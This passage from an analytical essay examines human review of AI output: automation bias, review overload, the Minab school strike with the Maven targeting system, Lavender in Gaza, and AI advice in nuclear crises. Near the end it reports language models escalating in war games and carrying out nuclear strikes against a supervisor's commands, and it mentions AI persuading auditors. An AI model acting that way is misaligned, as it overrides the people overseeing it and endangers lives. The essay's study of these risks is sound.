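On these numbers, people trust AI too little much more often than too much. The experiment's design may have encouraged that, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice and had no experience of the AI being right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found automation bias is worse when the automation is consistently accurate. Their experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because nobody could correct an answer without first receiving advice. The cadets were answering a survey for a small amount of course credit,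 under far less pressure than the crew of the Vincennes.

### When the human has the last word

The usual argument for review is that a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

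| Performance of people with AI | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one study, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, the AI's accuracy was again 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

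Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, which would explain both results. This is a problem for human review, since organisations often adopt an AI because it does the job better than their staff. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The analysis excluded tasks that people or AI cannot do alone, so it applies to reviewers but not to someone like the biohacker, who needs the software to do a calculation for him. Most of its experiments predate modern language models, but medical trials with these models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials from 2024 to 2026. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the later two, AI helped the doctors,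 but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that looks up medical sources and cites them, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA, the system they were checking, was right in 87.5% of the same cases.

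The physicians also made some new mistakes. In 48 cases, the physician's original answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Checking the sources was supposed to protect them, but they were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder in other ways.

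### More output than anyone can check

A reviewer who is good at finding errors may still let many through if he has too much to review. If an AI handles n cases a day and gets a share e of them wrong, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the number he misses each day is:

n × e × (1 − c)

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases. A reviewer who sees 50 cases a day and catches 80% of the errors misses an average of 0.2 a day, or one in a five-day week. If his employer gives him 1,000 cases a day, his time for each case in an eight-hour day falls from almost ten minutes to 29 seconds, so he is unlikely to still catch 80%. If he catches only 30%, he misses 14 errors a day, which is 70 times as many as before, with 20 times as many cases.

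To get back to 0.2 missed errors a day at the new pace, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 2% to less than 0.03%. In most jobs, 14 small errors a day would be a nuisance fixable later, but they would be far more serious if any one of them could start a war.

Software companies are already struggling to review the volume of code produced with AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes to its software from January 2024 to April 2026. Proposed changes grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

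| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these shares mean that roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

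The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that this measure would miss defects nobody had found yet. A reviewer who writes nothing may also have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. The study shows that human review became thinner at one company that was unusually keen on AI, but it does not show that this did any harm.

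*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the volume of changes can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped review. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviews did not find it easier to keep up. The company StrongDM has given up on human review and forbids it in the instructions to its AI agents.

This matters for catastrophic risk mainly because AI developers are among the companies affected. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A flaw in the code that trains a model can become part of the model, where it may be impossible to detect. Bodkin and colleagues think the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work too difficult for people to judge, which researchers have long worried about.

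### Checking a record against itself

More time does not help a reviewer who has the same wrong information as the AI. Suppose an AI recommends striking a building because a database lists it as a barracks, but the army left years ago and the building is now a clinic. The reviewer checks the same database, sees the building listed as a barracks and approves the strike. He followed the procedure and reasoned correctly from the information he had. The strike on Minab, in Iran, raises the same concern.

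A reviewer who relies on the same records as the AI adds little protection. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, whatever their cause, 0.4% of cases end in an error. But if three-quarters of the AI's errors come from false records that the reviewer also relies on, and the reviewer catches none of these and 80% of the rest, 1.6% of cases still end in an error. A second reviewer using the same records would reduce this only to 1.52%. The result would be much the same if the second check came from another institution that relied on the same AI model.

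People and AI can also fail on the same cases without sharing a source, because some cases are hard for both. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that the physicians' own first answers were wrong 48% of the time when the AI, CORA, was wrong, compared with 27% when it was right. A reviewer's average accuracy therefore overstates how much he will help when the AI is wrong.

Errors can also pass from the human to the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a diagnosis suggested by a doctor can end up in a model's answer as though the model had reached it independently. The doctor may then mistake his own opinion for a second opinion. Whether the error starts with the human or the AI, the remedy is information from another source. For the clinic, a recent photograph or a phone call to someone in the town would help more than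 a second reviewer.

### An AI that argues for its recommendation

Language models can also defend their recommendations very persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the researchers had paid the debaters to prepare and offered them bonuses. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

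Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

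The participants were members of the public, not operators reviewing an AI's work, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An expert would probably be harder to convince. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But an operator who asks an AI to justify its recommendation may get a similarly long answer, full of claims he has no time to check.

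The effect on participants' attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about review, because an operator has to be convinced only until he approves. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI with aims of its own could persuade its auditors. The auditors would still have formal control. Limiting how much an AI may write in support of a recommendation might help, although nobody appears to have tested this on operators.

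### What better review looks like

Review works best when reviewers have a task of their own instead of being asked whether the AI's answer looks right. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) compared three ways of planning a software project at one digital agency. Three teams of six people built the same web page. One team followed a plan written by Claude, one planned without AI, and one started from Claude's plan but had to hold a meeting to look for risks that Claude had missed.

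| Who made the plan | Risks foreseen, out of those that occurred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4 of 11 | 36.4% |
| People only | 11 of 14 | 78.6% |
| AI, with structured human review | 13 of 15 | 86.7% |

The team with structured review anticipated more of its problems than the other two teams did, and its total costs were only 1% higher than those of the team with the AI's plan. The required meeting guards directly against errors of omission because it made people search for what was missing from the list.

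However, this was one small project with one team per method, and the difference between 11 of 14 and 13 of 15 could easily be chance. The researchers also designed the review procedure after seeing how the other two teams did. The study gives some reason to think structured review is much better than no review, but hardly any evidence that it is better than people planning by themselves.

Accountability may help too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Reviewers also have to stay good at the work. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming tool with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. A company might therefore need its reviewers to do some of the work without AI, even if this is slower.

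Other remedies can backfire. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several fields, warns that detailed explanations can overwhelm people and encourage them to accept what the AI recommends. Staff who get too many alerts can learn to ignore all of them, so an organisation that adds a warning after every missed error may end up missing more errors.

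### The case for removing the human

If an AI is more accurate without human review, perhaps people should not make the final decision. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians using CORA were right 82.6% of the time, while CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Over 100,000 similar questions, letting the physicians decide would lead to about 4,900 more wrong answers than using CORA alone. This is a strong argument for letting the AI make frequent decisions whose mistakes can be corrected later, and a hospital that insists on reviewing such decisions should have to show that its doctors improve the results.

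Average accuracy, however, is a poor guide to rare, very harmful errors. Suppose a disaster does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error. A reviewer who doubled the number of ordinary errors but prevented nine out of ten disasters could lower average accuracy and still reduce total harm.

| Per million decisions | Ordinary errors | Disasters | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010,000 |
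| AI with a human reviewer | 20,000 | 1 | 1,020,000 |

The AI is more accurate on average when it works alone, yet the reviewer reduces the total harm by about 90%. An experiment would be very unlikely to reveal this, because a disaster would occur only about once in 100,000 decisions with the AI working alone, and the CORA study included 736 decisions.

That reply shows that accuracy scores can't settle the question, but a human reviewer might still fail to prevent the disasters. The reviewer may have learned from years of correct output to approve everything, or he may be looking at the same false record as the AI. He could even cause the disaster, as the crew of the Vincennes did. To be useful, he needs information the AI lacks or a reason to think its output makes no sense, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had in 1983 when he judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be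 false.

The case for a human decision is strongest when the action is irreversible and waiting would do little harm, and weakest when someone must decide within seconds. A person who has no time to examine the output adds delay but little protection. An organisation in that position can either find a way to allow more time or admit that the machine is making the decision.

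## AI-assisted military targeting

An army that wants to hit a thousand targets in a day has to choose them quickly, and some of the time it saves is time that somebody might have spent checking them. The United States uses a system called Maven for this work. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software on drone footage to recognise objects such as people and vehicles. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after protests, and the data analytics company Palantir stepped in. Palantir's product, the Maven Smart System, now does much more than analyse footage:

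1. It merges data. More than 150 inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, appear in a single program.
2. It identifies objects in the images and classifies them as possible targets.
3. It ranks the targets by importance. Anthropic's model Claude, whose military use led to a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon, helps with the ranking and summarises documents.
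4. It prepares strike options, recommending weapons, working out how much fuel a mission needs and drafting a legal justification for the strike.
5. A person approves or rejects the strike.

In November 2026, governments at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The fifth step would keep Maven outside that treaty, because the UN's definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it.

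Maven's main advantage over people is speed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. But Military Times cites Pentagon figures from a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then, but these figures do not justify approving its identifications without checking them.

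Identification matters most for targets that are moving or unknown. A building that has been on a target list for years has already been identified, and the danger is that the identification is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, on land that had once been part of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

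Other counts run from 155 to 182. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives both Amnesty International's figure of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 teachers. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), citing an Iranian broadcaster, also reports 168, but as the total death toll, including 123 children. Some reports have probably mistaken a total for a count of children. The United States has not confirmed any figure, and Amnesty has called on Iran to admit independent monitors.

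The school was easy to find. Satellite images from 2013 show it as part of the military compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website, was active on social media and appeared in Iranian business listings.

American records still classified the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 but never corrected the record.

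The incorrect record began to matter in late February, when the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some accounts say Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, has a target list that goes back decades, so these figures don't mean that AI discovered all the sites. The Minab site probably came from that list. Planners entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

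### What is known about the human checks

The military calls the steps from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". For the Minab strike, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders took part. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, investigators found that confidence in the site's classification as military stayed high at every stage. The lawyers would have removed the site from the target list if anyone had told them it was a school, but every reviewer seems to have started from the same false record.

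Normal practice was to review each target again in the last day or two before a strike, and a reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. Commanders can also use target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Centcom used it.

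None of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Their job was to map the surroundings of a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their number by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. The officials who told the Los Angeles Times about this did not know whether a review would have exposed the mistake, though it would at least have made somebody ask which civilians were nearby.

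In July CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the targeting system had displayed alerts to verify old records again (relayed in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). According to this account, much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and high-threat targets first, leaving fixed sites largely unverified. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american* adds that a senior officer had to approve any target based on old records before it could join the list. Senior commanders gave that approval despite the alerts to save time, and two of CNN's sources thought this contributed directly to the strike.

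If CNN's sources are right, these commanders saw the alerts and overrode them, so automation bias doesn't explain what they did. They had the authority to reject the target and enough information to know that the record needed work, but they chose not to take the time. Under the categories of operator described earlier, this is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake.

### Two explanations of the error

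In the weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that people were at fault for missing changes in satellite images and failing to put public information into the database. They thought AI was unlikely to make this kind of error because it can take in far more information than a human-led system. An internet search might have been enough to catch the error. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge, agreed. He told Military Times it was "almost definitely" a strike on coordinates somebody had supplied, and that the main problem was how close the base was to the school.

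By September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had told the Los Angeles Times that the old intelligence was one cause, along with the compressed timetable, the cuts in civilian protection and too much reliance on AI. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to notice stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

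These accounts could all be true. The officials who spoke in March explain how the error got into the records, and those who spoke in September explain why nobody caught it. Palantir's reply is compatible with both, because software can meet the terms of its contract while the people using it expect it to do something else. An officer who believes that Maven flags old records will assume that the record for an unflagged target has been checked, even though it hasn't.

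It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The false record was older than the system, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list in any case. But planners working at the old pace might have had to choose far fewer targets. Suppose it takes two hours to check one record against new images and public sources. Twenty analysts working ten-hour days could check 100 targets in a day, but 1,000 would take them ten days. A military that can prepare a list of 1,000 in minutes still needs ten days to check it, unless it speeds up the checking or skips it. Commanders and politicians decided how much checking to require, and Maven made it possible to attack on that scale without waiting.

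Minab is strong evidence that a false record can pass through a long series of human reviews. It is weaker evidence that the AI was necessary to the outcome, which it must have been for Minab to count as harm caused by a human-AI system.

The full inquiry might settle some of this. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported in March that a general from outside Centcom would lead it. The officials who spoke in September said it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published it by then and apparently still had not by late November. Nearly everything known about its contents comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software, the analysts or the politicians.

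A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime, because it had not taken feasible precautions to verify the target. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence". In November an Iranian vice-president said that Iran had started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

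### Software that checks the record

AI could plausibly have prevented the strike. Computers can compare every site on a target list with recent satellite images, maps and websites from outside the military database, which no human team could do in a few days. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

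But a check of this kind also gives commanders a reason to do less checking themselves, and some of Centcom's staff had relied on Maven to do the checking before it had this function. It would also be much better at finding a school with a website than a family sheltering in an abandoned warehouse. The software's confidence may be a poor guide to which of its answers need review. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions, while reporting 90% confidence. If commanders can override a warning to save time, a better warning helps only when they are willing to wait.

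### Earlier strikes in Syria and Somalia

The AI's contribution is clearer in a smaller case from 2019. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, most surveillance focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who said friends were driving him home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the US military rejected his claim.

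Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was inside, and the commander had to decide during a raid. If the account is correct, this small case meets the conditions for a human-AI system better than Minab does, because the commander would not have known about the vehicle without the software, and the software could not order an attack.

Single cases don't show whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. To get closer to an answer, Shabibi used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the figures:

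| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose by 54. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes. The other 19 correspond to the higher death rate per strike, but they also depend partly on the number of strikes. At the old number of strikes, the higher rate would have added only about eight deaths.

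Most of the rise would therefore have occurred even if each strike had been no more dangerous than before. Even if AI makes weapons more precise, as its advocates often promise, they can still kill more civilians if an army uses them much more often. Shabibi points out that a system meant to find more targets and attack them sooner can be expected to increase the number of strikes.

The higher rate is weaker evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the underlying risk to civilians had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap this large fairly often. A few very deadly strikes could also account for all 19 of the deaths that match the higher rate.

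The United States loosened its rules for strikes at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The rules changed nine months before Maven, and strikes had already surged that spring, so part of the "before" period falls under the new policy.

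New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that counts of American strikes in Somalia may include other forces' strikes if the criteria are broad, because several forces operate there. The United States has also not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot run the much better test of comparing strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not.

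Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair response to claims that it did, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

### Target lists in Gaza

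In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender in its war in Gaza, and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army relied heavily on the list early in the war although it knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

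On those figures, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, and one officer could have approved all of it in 206 hours. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that its analysts had to examine every target independently. Both sides agree that a person was involved between the software's output and the strike, but they disagree about what that person did. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice that a target is a woman, but not to find out whether a man belongs to an armed group.

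### Whether targeting could cause a global catastrophe

None of these cases comes close to ten million deaths. Killing that many people would take about 65,000 strikes as deadly as the one on Minab. At Somalia's later rate of 0.52 civilian deaths per strike, it would take more than 19 million strikes, or 53 years at 1,000 a day. Software can list that many targets, but an army also needs missiles, aircraft and crews to strike them. Once it has more targets than weapons, listing targets faster does little to increase the number of strikes.

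A government that set out to kill civilians could kill many more than targeting mistakes would. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with simple weapons and partly by using lists of people to kill. AI could make such lists much longer and more accurate. The government would still need enough people or armed machines to carry out the killing. A massacre inside one country could also be among the worst crimes in history and still fall far short of a global catastrophe.

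Conventional wars have also killed tens of millions of people. AI-assisted targeting could help start or prolong such a war, but most of the deaths would come from the war as a whole, including from hunger, disease and the destruction of cities, and it would be difficult to say what share the AI caused.

Escalation is the more plausible route, because it does not require the targeting system to find millions of victims. The planners of the attack on Iran wanted to paralyse its military before Tehran could respond. A similar opening attack on a nuclear-armed state might convince its leaders that they were about to lose their missiles. The risk could be greater if a database still listed a nuclear command post as an ordinary barracks. An army might destroy it on the first day without knowing what it had hit, and the other side would have little reason to believe that it was an accident.

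Mehr News' *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* quotes the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, nine months after the strike, saying he was certain that the Americans had known about the school and the children in it. He treated the strike as deliberate, though the reports on the Pentagon's inquiry describe an old record that nobody had corrected. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but leaders who have them might have to judge a similar mistake within minutes.

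## AI advice in nuclear crises

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a president who hears that missiles are on the way may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch his own before they arrive. He has no time to study satellite data or read intelligence reports. Other people and machines have to tell him what is happening, and AI can influence what they tell him even if only he can give the order. It can do this at four points:

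- *Early warning*: software judges whether a flash or a radar echo looks like a missile.
- *Intelligence summaries*: a language model reduces thousands of reports to a page, which also settles what the president won't read.
- *Predictions of intent*: a model estimates whether an adversary's troop movements are an exercise or preparations for war.
- *Ranked options*: a model lists possible responses in order of merit and leaves others out.

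These influences can add up. Suppose that a hostile nuclear state moves its mobile missile launchers out of their garages. The summary mentions the launchers but omits a report that the same unit trains every autumn. The prediction relies on the summary and puts the chance of an attack at 30%. The list of options then starts with a strike on the launchers, because that works best if an attack is coming. The president may think hard and choose freely, but the missing report has already made a strike look better than the other options.

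In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues distinguished AI that gives advice from AI with the authority to act. They thought advice was safer because a human oversees it, but warned that leaders might come to rely on it and carry out the AI's proposals with little thought. This would be an extreme case of automation bias and would in effect leave the AI in charge.

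Nuclear weapons could also reach the threshold for a global catastrophe much more easily than targeting software or cyberattacks could. About a hundred explosions as deadly as the one at Hiroshima would kill ten million people. The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia has 1,710, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke thought that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because of their cost and the limits on production. They thought the use of AI in and around nuclear forces had much more potential to cause one. That seems right, since the arsenals already exist and AI would only have to contribute to a wrong decision to use them.

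### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of a person rejecting a computer's nuclear warning occurred on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was a malfunction. No missiles arrived, and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

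Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the satellites had detected and whether to believe it, so he was part of the decision support himself. He contributed knowledge that the computer did not use. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

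Petrov later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. The officers and politicians above him might also have dismissed it, so nobody knows how close the Soviet Union came to launching. If the attack had been real, his report would have wasted some of the few minutes his superiors had. Still, an officer with only the satellite data would have had much less reason to doubt the alarm.

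### When to believe an alarm

How much belief an alarm deserves depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. If p is the *prior*, the chance of an attack that day before anyone hears the alarm, then the chance that an alarm is real is:

P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

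With a prior of 1 in 100,000 for an attack on any given day, 100 million days would include about 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms on the other days. Only about 1% of the alarms would be real, even though the detector is right on about 99.9% of days.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
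| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A leader is right to take the same alarm more seriously in a crisis than on a quiet day, but nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, so leaders have to estimate it from intelligence analysis and their own judgement. AI could therefore make a false alarm much more dangerous without being part of the warning system, simply by convincing a leader that the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 100,000.

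The same arithmetic shows how much Petrov's knowledge changed the odds. In the tense autumn of 1983, a Soviet leader might have put the prior probability of an attack as high as 1 in 100, which would make the alarm 91% likely to be real. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, while nearly every malfunction would report that few, the chance of an attack falls from 91% to 9%. If a separate radar, as accurate as the satellites, still detects nothing once the missiles should be in range, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

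### Counting the same evidence twice

New evidence of an attack should raise a leader's estimate that one is under way, but an AI report can look like new evidence when it relies on the same data as the alarm.

Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000 and a satellite sensor picks up a flash. The sensor data goes to a detector, which gives an alarm, and to an AI that writes the president's intelligence summary. The AI correctly calculates a 1% chance of an attack. An officer then tells the president about the alarm. The president takes the 1% as his prior and treats the alarm as new evidence, although both come from the same flash, and arrives at 91%.

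The right answer is still 1%, because the AI's estimate already included the alarm. The president went wrong because he didn't know that both reports came from the same sensor. Neither the AI nor the officer made a mistake. If the president also counted a prediction of the enemy's intent that relied on that sensor as a third piece of evidence, he would reach 99.99%.

Alarms from two independent detectors would justify a figure of 91%. The president can't tell this case from a single alarm reported twice by counting the reports on his desk. He needs to know where each report came from, and a fluent summary can hide this, for example by describing one flash as "multiple indications of a launch". Ignoring the summary would also be a mistake, because it will often mix the alarm with something new, such as an intercepted order. His staff could ask for a second estimate that leaves out the satellite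 data, and then factor in the alarm once.

Even new evidence can mislead if the president's own actions produced it. If he puts his forces on alert because of the 91%, the other side may see this and do the same. An AI monitoring the other side's bases would correctly report that the forces there were preparing for war, but it might treat this as confirmation of the original alarm unless it took the president's order into account.

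### Language models in war games

Nobody can test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games. In each game run by Rivera and colleagues, one language model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. One of the five was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its results are weak evidence about the models people normally use.

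*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in these games, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare. It also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models in which nuclear strikes went ahead against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with those of teams simulated by three OpenAI models. The game involved a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and it had no nuclear options. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the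 weapon misfired and killed some of the militia.

The newer models behaved less like the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were less aggressive than the experts in at least one way, since they were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon to choose targets.

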